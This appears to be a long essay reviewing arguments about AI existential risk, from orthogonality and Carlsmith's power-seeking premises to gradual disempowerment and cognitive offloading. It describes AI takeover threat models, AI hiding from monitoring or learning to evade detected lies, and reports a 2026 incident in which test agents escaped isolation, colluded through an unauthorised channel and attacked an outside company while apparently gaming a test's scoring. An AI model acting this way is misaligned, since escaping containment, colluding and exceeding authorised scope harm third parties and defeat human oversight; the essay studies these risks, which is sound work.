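Bostrom's case for orthogonality defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at finding the plans that best serve a given end. That skill does not determine what the end is. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing. It might also learn what people mean by "good" and "right", but that knowledge would not make it start trying to win or to reduce poverty.

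The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible, but people easily misread it as a claim about which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the view that almost any motivation can accompany high intelligence from the much stronger view that high intelligence is about as likely to accompany any one motivation as any other. Bostrom's argument supports only the weaker view. If the stronger view were true, a benevolent AI would be very unlikely, because few conceivable goals involve people living well.

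A reader of Aaronson and Barak's post on the five worlds argued, roughly, that there are far more ways for a self-improving AI to end up with values unlike ours than with values like ours. Aaronson answered that the AI systems people are likely to build are nowhere near a random sample of possible minds, just as almost none of the functions that computer scientists study behave like a function picked at random. He concluded that nobody knows what such systems would do, so disaster can't be presumed, but it can't be ruled out either.

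The danger therefore depends on what goals real training produces. Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which training can go wrong:

- *Reward misspecification.* Developers reward something slightly different from what they want. One system that they had built to win a boat-racing video game earned its reward from points, and it learned to steer in circles, collecting points forever, instead of finishing the race.
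- *Goal misgeneralisation.* The reward is right, but the system learns an aim that matches it only during training. In another game, a system learned to pick up shields because they protected it from monsters. It went on collecting shields in places that had no monsters.

These mistakes were easy to see and harmed nobody. They show that training can give a system a goal nobody intended, but not how often this would happen in a system that has learned from most of what people have written. Aaronson thought such learning might make the problem easier in some respects, since developers can tell a language model how to behave and it understands them. He added that the problem also becomes harder, because failures matter more as systems become more capable. Even a system that understands an instruction perfectly may not adopt its purpose as a goal.

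### Why survival and resources serve most goals

Suppose that an AI has the harmless-sounding goal of proving as many mathematical theorems as possible. The intermediate goals that Carlsmith takes from Bostrom would all help:

- *Staying in operation*, because a system that people have switched off proves nothing.
- *Keeping its present goal*, because if people retrained it to write poetry, it would prove fewer theorems.
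- *Improving its own abilities*, because a better mathematician proves more.
- *Developing technology*, such as faster computers.
- *Gaining resources*, because money pays for computing time and research assistants.

An experiment at OpenAI produced a rudimentary version of the last of these. Researchers trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. The hiders nevertheless learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith concedes that the setting was very simple and that it's unclear how much the players planned. They may have found useful moves by chance through long practice, without representing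 the value of resources.

An AI's intermediate goals could lead to the loss of human minds because people use energy, land, water and computers that the AI could use for its own purposes, and because they can switch it off, retrain it, or build a rival. If it can overcome their resistance without losing more than it would gain, its goal gives it a reason to do so, unless the goal includes people's welfare or rules out such methods. It could then kill people, confine them, or run the world in a way that leaves no habitable climate or food supply.

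In Carlsmith's account, people matter to the AI only as obstacles, competitors or sources of useful labour, and it need not hate them. He contrasts such an AI with contamination from an accident at a nuclear plant, which spreads and is hard to remove but does not *try* to stay. An AI whose goal conflicts with the clean-up would work against the people doing it.

One objection is that people are intelligent and mostly don't seek power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much effort it takes to gain power. Most people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, though hardly anyone devotes their life to building a billion-dollar company. People also have abilities close to those of their neighbours, and are restrained by laws, habits and conscience. This explains much of ordinary decency, but it also suggests that an AI under strong external constraints might behave well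 for as long as those constraints lasted.

Other critics argue that humans are ambitious because evolution rewarded ambition, and that AI has a different history. By itself, this doesn't answer the argument, which is about whether power is useful, not where a desire for it comes from. A stronger version of the objection is that AI developers can try to build systems that avoid seeking power, which evolution never tried to do with living creatures. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends electricity to only one of two towns during storms. It does harm, but it doesn't hack into other computers or resist repair. If training reliably limited failures to this kind, misalignment would be a serious nuisance but not an existential threat. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy, because a system that understands the world well enough to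 see how power would help would have to keep rejecting plans that use it.

Critics have also examined the intermediate goals one by one. According to Bales and colleagues, Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. A misaligned AI would then face the same problem as its developers, and might have a reason not to start an intelligence explosion. Eric Drexler, also cited in their survey, argues that people could build very advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. That may be possible, but AI companies already run many planning agents because they are useful.

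### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 for the funder Open Philanthropy, and set out the argument so that readers could assign a probability to each step. The argument concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world well enough to predict what gaining or keeping power would achieve.

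In 2023 the forecasting firm Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, how likely Carlsmith's premises were to be true. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
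|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
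| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's total comes from multiplying his numbers:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

In May 2022 he raised this estimate to more than 10%. He had already called the original figure unstable, because it ranged from about 1% to about 40% depending on whether he used optimistic or pessimistic numbers for each premise.

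Because the total is a product, halving any one probability halves the total. How much the total can rise depends on the premise. Making premise 6 certain would raise it only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while making premise 5 certain would raise it to almost 13%. Someone who thinks the AI agents of 2026 have already shown premises 1 and 2 to be true gets about 10%, with the other probabilities unchanged.

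The same arithmetic shows where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree. Combining their numbers for premises 1 to 3 with his for premises 4 to 6 gives a total of about 10%, while the reverse combination gives about 0.1%. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that people would build AI with dangerous tendencies, but they were much more confident that people would contain it. They were also much less sure that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. That last question is mostly one of value, as Carlsmith pointed out, so skill at forecasting gives their answer no special authority.

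He takes the danger seriously but gives premise 5 only 40%, for several reasons. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the loss of all human control. An AI that tried to gain power would need to hide from monitoring, obtain computers and money, and gain access to factories or human workers. It would face defenders with their own AI systems, and probably other misaligned systems with different goals. However, it might coordinate with copies of itself better than people coordinate with each other.

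Many AI systems could compete with one another for power and leave people with none. Carlsmith's argument does not require a single system to dominate, which Thorstad doubted could happen if progress were slow. Similarly, chimpanzees have no influence over what happens to them today, even though no single person or government rules the world.

Several critics thought the method itself pushed the estimate down. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* calls 5% "much too low". A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Forecasters who answer six questions in turn may forget to assume that the earlier answers were yes, and may hesitate to give any answer close to 100%. A catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false, so the product of the six probabilities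 is a lower bound.

Carlsmith acknowledged all these problems. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six by then. The superforecasters' separate answers multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the overall probability they gave. Part of that gap may be statistical, because multiplying the median answers to several questions doesn't necessarily give the median of everyone's totals. The total is useful mainly for finding which premise two people disagree about.

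### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize the logic of the argument. They reduce it to two premises, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise requires *general* intelligence, because only an AI with a broad understanding of its situation could defeat humanity. The second, known as orthogonality, concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of choosing means to a given end. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

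The objection is serious because general intelligence, as Müller and Cannon understand it, includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. An AI that can outthink every government could presumably also consider whether making paperclips is worth doing. They expect such a system to look for rational and ethical coherence, which might lead it to give up an arbitrary goal. An AI that couldn't reflect on its goal would keep it, but might be too limited to threaten humanity.

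Haggstrom (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the original argument is "very much alive and kicking". Bales and colleagues are also unpersuaded, pointing out that many people in history had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without ever undergoing the moral self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe.

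To take power, an AI needs particular abilities, such as hacking, persuasion, weapons research and planning. Bales and colleagues suggest calling this collection "supercapability" rather than "intelligence". Restating both premises in terms of these abilities helps the original argument, because it removes the word "intelligence", which supposedly changes its meaning. Müller and Cannon would then have to show that no system could have the abilities without also reconsidering its goals.

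The ability to reflect on its goal doesn't determine what an AI will conclude. An AI that considers replacing its goal has to judge the replacement by some standard, and the standard it already has is its current goal. Most replacements look bad by that standard. For example, a theorem-proving AI would judge caring about people to be a worse goal because it would lead to fewer theorems.

Müller and Cannon could still be right about the AI systems that people build. Carlsmith notes that high intelligence might tend to come with certain goals in practice, even if every combination is possible in principle. Systems that learn from human writing might acquire human moral concerns along with human knowledge. But that would be an effect of that kind of training, and only experiments could establish it.

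### Yudkowsky and Barak on whether AI would conserve people

Yudkowsky argued that an AI with thousands of small desires could be as deadly as one obsessed with paperclips. He had in mind a system in which 90% of the desires are easy to satisfy, but the other 10% can absorb every resource in the nearby galaxies. Once the easy desires are satisfied, the AI uses everything else to pursue the rest. People survive only if one of its desires specifically requires it.

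Barak answered that a thousand such desires are basically the same as one. He thought the strength of its goals made Yudkowsky's AI dangerous. Humanity has no goal for which it would use up the galaxies, and most people would recoil from using up even the Earth. In recent history, people have come to put more value on preserving other species. Barak asked why AI would be different and considered two possible answers.

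The first was that training by optimisation might produce single-minded systems. Barak said that deep learning does nearly the opposite, because a model trained to predict the next word picks up many abilities that its developers never directly rewarded. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI will care only about its training objective, but a weaker reason to expect it to care about people, since training that produces unplanned abilities could also produce unplanned goals.

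The second was that an AI able to foresee the future would know that it had no use for people. Barak thinks the future is too uncertain for that, however intelligent the AI. A system that meant to survive for a very long time would have to be cautious, as Harvard is with its endowment. Destroying an intelligent carbon-based species would be irreversible, and the system could hardly be sure that the species would never be useful.

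Another reader, who signed as Paul, pointed out that an AI could keep the option of using people by holding a few of them in small zoos or storing human DNA. Leaving people free would be riskier, because they might build a competing AI. An AI that is uncertain about the future therefore has reason to preserve the species, but also to confine people. Barak's argument is a reason to think extinction is less likely, but it does little to show that humans would stay in control.

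Barak is more convincing about the strength of goals, and a third reader, Shion Arita, explained why. People have desires that could fill a galaxy partly because natural selection favored ancestors who reproduced more. AI systems did not evolve this way, so it isn't obvious why their wants would be unlimited. Yudkowsky's argument works if even a small share of an AI's goals is insatiable, but he asserted this share without deriving it from how people train AI.

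### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until recently, most of the evidence for unintended power-seeking came from toy examples like hide-and-seek. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents, was far more serious. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The first reports had described a single agent. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

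In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Carlsmith's 2021 list of possible power-seeking behaviors includes breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. The July agents did all three. But Jackson pointed out that they were pursuing a task people had given them, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

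Instrumental convergence is the prediction that an AI with an ordinary goal will seek access and resources that nobody meant it to have whenever they help it achieve that goal. Agents that attacked another company to do well on a test fit this prediction closely. They were assigned the test, but the prediction does not require an AI to invent its own final goal.

Nothing in METR's finding suggests that the agents wanted lasting control over anything. Doing well on a test is a narrow aim that ends when the test does. The test also called for hacking, so part of the failure was that the agents used the skill being tested on a target outside the test. An AI that sought power during an unrelated task, such as bookkeeping, would be stronger evidence of a general tendency.

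The incidents are therefore evidence mostly for Carlsmith's first three premises. Companies are building planning agents, have strong reasons to do so, and cannot yet keep them reliably within bounds. The damage was far below a trillion dollars, and OpenAI contained the agents once it knew about them, so premises 4 and 5, on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most, remain almost as uncertain as before. However, OpenAI did not discover the attack until a week after it ended, and the ability to switch a system off does not help people who haven't noticed what it is doing.

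Carlsmith calls such events "warning shots". They can prompt corrections such as recalls, new laws and better safety practice. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a small example of this. But he says they may not be enough, because noticing a problem doesn't solve it and competitors may carry on regardless. A repair may also change a system's visible behaviour without changing its underlying goal. For example, a system that developers penalise for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

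More capable systems will be better at predicting what people will catch, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grows. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a related ability among the preconditions of the argument for this risk. Some systems must be able to identify themselves as AI systems and detect whether they are in training or in real use. GPT-6.1 Astra visibly failed its tests, which gave OpenAI the chance to act. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a better test result would have been good news, but it could not by itself have shown whether the model also stays within its limits outside tests.

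### What would happen to human minds

Human intelligence is lost on this route because people die or because they lose all control over what happens. Carlsmith's premise 5 requires only loss of control, and he notes that an AI could gain most of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. (People might also lose their influence to AI systems that have no misaligned goals.)

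Either outcome could happen without anyone's thinking getting worse. Chimpanzees did not become less clever when humans came to dominate the planet, but their intelligence didn't help them.

Human thinking ability still matters because better thinkers are more likely to solve the technical problem in time. Carlsmith also lists deeper human reliance on AI and weaker human institutions among the things a power-seeking system might try to bring about. A decline in human thinking could make a takeover easier, but the argument does not depend on it.

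If Paul is right about the zoos, the two outcomes might be hard to tell apart. An AI that kept a few hundred people, or only their DNA, in case they proved useful would preserve the biological capacity for human thought. But nearly everyone who had been using that capacity would be gone, and any survivors would have no say in what happened.

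## Institutions that stop needing human thought

People could lose control of what happens even if no AI system tries to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, call this *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in all three.

The argument starts with why institutions serve people. Laws, votes and property rights are part of the reason, but institutions have also never been able to run without people. A firm needs staff and customers, a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a religion needs believers. People whom an institution needs can bargain with it, even without formal power over it. They lose that bargaining position if AI does their work better or more cheaply. This can happen even if the AI does exactly what its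 buyer wants and every manager who buys it acts sensibly.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, therefore calls this a "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they then face gradual disempowerment. The commentary adds that the process is "gradual" compared with a sudden takeover, and might take only a few years.

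### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, AI replaces human labour first and then human decisions about what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest. Most people live on wages, and firms have to treat workers tolerably because workers can leave. That pressure disappears when a firm no longer needs its workers. Firms would still need customers, but people without wages buy little, and other firms can be customers too. A company that kept people in charge on principle would have higher costs and make decisions more slowly than its rivals, which would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

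*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will probably compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, rather than with fully independent AI systems. If the people in these teams mostly approve what the assistant proposes, and the teams outcompete people who work alone, important work could drift away from human values even while a person still holds every post. The study does not treat deference as harmful in itself. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, hasn't lost control of her life.

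In culture, AI replaces writers, musicians, teachers and companions, as well as part of the audience, since AI systems increasingly read what other AI systems have written. Until now ideas could spread only through human minds, so a practice that ruined its followers tended to die out. This was a weak check, as the long history of foot-binding shows, but machines that produce, select and pass on ideas would weaken it further. Media companies would still compete for human attention as long as people had money or votes, but attention is a poor measure of welfare because people spend hours on things they later regret.

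In the state, AI replaces clerks, police officers and soldiers, and taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages. Governments have often granted rights when they needed people's money or military service. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that doesn't need its citizens' labour has little incentive to represent them. It might run the country very well and still leave them no way to change its course.

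States funded by oil are a partial test of this argument, because their revenue also comes from something other than most people's work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. A state's independence from its citizens' labour may therefore be more likely to prevent democracy from developing than to destroy a democracy that already works.

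Losses in one area weaken people in the others. People with less income have less to spend on unions, newspapers and election campaigns. Voters who get their opinions from AI companies' systems may find it hard to agree on rules for those companies. A government that does not depend on voters has less reason to tax AI profits and share them out, so workers can't count on it to replace their lost wages. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps a similar path step by step, from AI displacing labour to people losing their autonomy.

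These links matter because people normally use one institution to repair another. Voters regulate firms, journalists expose ministers, and workers strike against laws they oppose. If people lost their bargaining position only in the economy, they could vote for a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss in all three areas at once, which would leave people poorly placed to repair any of them.

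### A falling share of the world's thinking

A small calculation shows how human thought could lose its place without getting any worse. Suppose that people do 99 units of thinking a year, and always will. AI does 1 unit in the starting year, and its output doubles every year. After *t* years, the human share of all thinking is

99 ÷ (99 + 2^*t*).

| Years from the start | Human thinking | AI thinking | Human share |
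|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 99 | 8 | 92.5% |
| 5 | 99 | 32 | 75.6% |
| 7 | 99 | 128 | 43.6% |
| 10 | 99 | 1,024 | 8.8% |
| 13 | 99 | 8,192 | 1.2% |

AI passes human output after about 6.6 years. By year 13 people do about 1.2% of the thinking, although nobody thinks less than before. The human share falls slowly for the first few years, and most of the drop comes between years 5 and 10. If AI output doubled every two years, it would take twice as long to reach each row. If growth stopped after year 5, people would keep doing three quarters of the thinking indefinitely.

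The numbers are invented, and it is not obvious what a unit of thinking would be. A million AI agents that rewrite advertisements all day would count as far more thinking than a judge who spends an afternoon on one ruling, but the judge may decide a great deal and the agents almost nothing. Even with a perfect measure, the calculation would show only that human thought had become a small part of the total. Concluding that human thought had been displaced requires the further premise that influence depends on share of the total.

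### Owners, voters and pensioners

Many people already have influence far out of proportion to the work they do. Shareholders can dismiss a board without having worked for the company. Voters can replace a government while doing almost none of its work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they receive an income and politicians court them. So people could still be in charge with only a 1.2% share of the work.

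In August 2025, the interviewer Rob Wiblin raised an objection with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper. If people own and operate all the AI systems, they receive the profits, so humanity as a whole has no less income than before. This is correct for total income, but most people own little and live mainly on what they earn from work, so the income would go to a different and much smaller group unless governments redistributed it. Owners also need courts and police to enforce their claims, and they need to understand the business well enough to notice when its managers are serving themselves. Enforcing claims and overseeing managers both become harder if AI runs the courts and the business.

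Voters similarly depend on other people. An election changes a government because officials hand over their offices, soldiers stay in barracks or obey the winner, and taxpayers would make trouble if the officials or soldiers didn't. All of these people could refuse to cooperate. In Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia, no human subordinates are left to refuse an order, so a vote loses that support.

Pensioners seem the best counterexample, because they keep their influence as a class after they stop working. But workers have a personal interest in paying for pensions, since they expect to grow old and many have parents who live on pensions. AI systems do not retire, so this reason would not apply if they did the work. Pensioners also vote, which again raises the question of who enforces votes.

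These cases suggest that "influence follows share" is too strong a premise. People can keep influence with a tiny share of the work as long as someone who is needed will enforce their claims. So far, those enforcers have always been human. AI could take over enforcement too. The outcome would then depend on whom the AI obeys, and if it followed the law faithfully, people's rights might be more secure than they are today.

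Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that firms and ministries develop and run most AI systems, so a well-aligned system will usually serve one of them. They argue that if these organisations care about people mainly because they need them, perfectly obedient AI makes the problem worse. Duvenaud adds that competition could push people aside even if everyone had a personal AI fully loyal to them.

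People can also keep formal authority after losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous and keep their official powers, but no longer affect the direction of civilisation. The British monarchy is a small-scale example. Every Act of Parliament still requires royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. A human committee that approved every decision of an AI-run ministry could be in the same position.

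*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models part of this process mathematically. The AI in the model only gives advice, and it aims at something other than the user's power. The main change from simpler models is that the user's reliance on the AI can grow over time. With that change, it has to be proved, rather than assumed, that people are safe with an AI that can only answer questions.

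### Handing over on purpose

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI might do better on every count and even increase people's effective control over their situation. If so, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

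Delegation is not always a loss. A person who hires a competent lawyer usually gets more of what she wants than one who defends herself in court. She also keeps some control, because she can dismiss the lawyer and tell roughly whether the case went well. Delegation to AI likewise leaves people with a real say over their lives if they can still set the aims, judge the results and take decisions back. Without those abilities, they may still have excellent lives, but human thought no longer determines what happens.

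The same critique includes a guess that disasters of this kind are about ten times less likely than catastrophes from misalignment or extreme concentration of power. Duvenaud is far more worried and gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Both figures are personal judgments, and they don't directly conflict because his covers more than gradual disempowerment.

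Concentration of power is different from complete gradual disempowerment. If a hundred people owned all the AI and ran the world through it, nearly everyone else would be displaced, but human thought would still decide what happened. Disempowerment would be complete only if the hundred also lost control. That could happen if competition forced each of them to let AI make decisions that no person could follow, but owners with so much to lose would have strong reasons to resist.

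### Kasirzadeh's route through collapse

Institutions may work better than ever in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers a future in which they fail. Her *accumulative* hypothesis is that a series of smaller harms from AI wears down society's ability to recover, until an event that a healthier society could have survived causes a permanent collapse. She contrasts this with the usual *decisive* picture, in which one superintelligent system causes the catastrophe directly.

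Her main example is set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each person has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. These figures are fictional, not a forecast. She calls the combination a "perfect storm", although none of these harms would end civilisation alone.

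Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. Protests turn into riots. After years of fake videos, nobody trusts official announcements, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as a local problem that quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, most of those economies and supply chains recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She leaves open how to recognise the threshold beyond which a society can no longer correct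 itself, and proposes studying it with computer simulations.

The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would threaten human intelligence mainly through death and degradation, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe displacement. A collapse could kill enormous numbers of people and destroy much of what they know. But it would probably also shut down many of the data centres and power stations AI depends on, so the survivors would have to make their own decisions again.

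But the same early losses could contribute to either outcome. People who have lost income, trust and political influence are less able to repair a damaged society or to take back control from one that works well without them.

### Jedlička on conflict and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both accounts leave out most of what people would do in response. He thinks they contain only feedback that makes the risk worse and portray a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but they assume security forces equipped with AI would hold it off.

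Jedlička expects at least three things to interrupt the process of disempowerment. First, people reinterpret what is happening to them, and their interpretation affects events, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Second, people organise. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology, opposed by a movement of those who lost work or autonomy to it. Third, countries differ. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would affect how AI spreads in each place, so he doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world.

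He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people react strongly enough to an expected technological singularity to redirect AI development. This could happen before the technology arrives, or prevent it from arriving. A prediction that AI will take over could then be self-defeating, because people frightened by it might prevent the takeover.

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have published a reply. Jedlička's description is not quite fair to Kasirzadeh's paper, however. Its diagram of the accumulative route has a zigzag line, which Kasirzadeh explains as local recoveries. She also mentions negative feedback, which contains a problem until the problem passes a threshold. In her scenario, citizens resist surveillance, and the story ends in riots and war. But Jedlička has a point about the effects of these reactions. In Kasirzadeh's account, resistance to surveillance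 leads governments to watch people more closely, the riots speed up the collapse, and no protest movement is shown succeeding.

Such victories are possible, but some of Jedlička's own examples are discouraging. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Hollywood writers had more success in 2023, when their strike won limits on the use of AI.

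The writers could win because the studios needed them. A strike by people whose work AI can do equally well costs their employer nothing, and a tax revolt does little to a government that no longer relies on their taxes. Resistance works largely because institutions depend on people, and gradual disempowerment would remove that dependence. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when people are still necessary and have the most reason to expect their protests to work.

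*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge. They could if they noticed them in time. Open conflict would make the loss of human control visible, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in control may be too subtle to detect until people have already given up their authority.

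Jedlička doesn't rule out disempowerment. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a seemingly sudden uprising, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have done so before. His critique gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't establish who would win the conflicts.

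### Evidence from jobs and firms

Employment records show much less change than these scenarios might suggest. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots are useful, and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average. The chatbots had no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 1%. But the surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work alone for hours.

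American data suggest that beginners have fared worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the country's largest payroll company. They found that after generative AI came into wide use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same exposed occupations was stable or growing. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing young workers, but comparing occupations can't rule out every other cause.

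The two studies are compatible, because firms can hire fewer beginners without cutting the pay or hours of existing staff. Both also fit the survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cited, in which few firms had noticed any effect on employment.

Jobs are only an indirect measure of influence, however. An official who approves 200 AI decisions an hour without reading them still counts as employed, so displacement could go far without appearing in employment figures. Retired people, by contrast, stop working but keep their influence. A better measure would be how often people's judgment changes the result, based on how many AI recommendations they reject and whether those rejections stand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that even for military systems, researchers still lack a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment.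 The open problems listed by Kulveit and colleagues include how to distinguish helpful assistance from displacement and how to find the points beyond which people have lost too much influence.

AI companies come closest to the world the argument describes. On Anthropic's most-used agent platform, the human share of decisions is already negligible, yet people still choose the research goals. At least for now, Anthropic's staff have kept their influence while making a very small share of the decisions, as owners and voters do.

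They can do so partly because they understand the work well enough to direct it. Most of them learned it by doing the routine tasks that firms used to give to beginners and now increasingly give to AI.

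## Loss of individual thinking ability

Psychologists call it *cognitive offloading* when someone uses an outside aid, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a chatbot that drafts a letter, to do mental work they would otherwise do themselves. *Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of practice, or never acquiring it. People have always offloaded mental work, mostly without harm. The threat to human intelligence depends on how often offloading leads to deskilling and how severe the loss is.

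Altman said in 2026 that "cognitive atrophy" gets too little attention. The remark is notable because he heads a company that sells chatbots and has little commercial reason to say this, but it is not evidence about anyone's abilities.

### How an aid could weaken its user

The proposed mechanism has five steps. Suppose that a student is learning to add fractions:

1. She types a problem into a chatbot and gets the full solution within seconds.
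2. She makes less effort, because she no longer has to find the method herself.
3. She learns less, or forgets sooner.
4. Her confidence and persistence fall, so the next problem looks harder than it is.
5. She turns to the chatbot more often, which brings her back to the first step.

Some evidence for the second and third steps predates chatbots. In 2011 researchers described a "Google effect", in which people who expect to have internet access tend to remember how to find information but not the information itself. Researchers at University College London later found that when people set an external reminder for a task, the part of the brain that normally reflects future plans was less active. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* describes both findings and treats the second as a sensible use of the brain, which gains nothing by storing what a reminder already stores.

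*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests two causes for the fourth step. People who are used to getting answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary work takes too long. And if they never struggle through a problem alone, they don't find out what they are capable of, so they can't judge when it is worth carrying on.

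*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) calls this loop a "cognitive debt cycle" but presents it only as a possibility. Its evidence is a survey of 299 students in science, technology and mathematics, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). A survey can show that students who trust AI more also report thinking less, but not that one causes the other. The study also found that older students and more experienced users were not automatically more careful, which counts against the hope that people will outgrow the habit.

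At least three different things could decline in such a loop:

- *Particular skills*, such as adding fractions or finding the error in a program.
- *Willingness to try*, meaning whether someone attempts a hard problem and how soon they give up.
- *Basic capacities*, such as attention, reasoning and working memory (the ability to keep several things in mind while using them). Nearly every skill draws on these.

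A woman who has forgotten how to add fractions can relearn it quickly if she is willing and her basic capacities are intact. If her working memory had declined, she would find it harder to relearn fractions or anything else. Most of the experiments measured particular skills, although headlines about AI making people stupid suggest a loss of basic capacities.

### Skills that people never acquire

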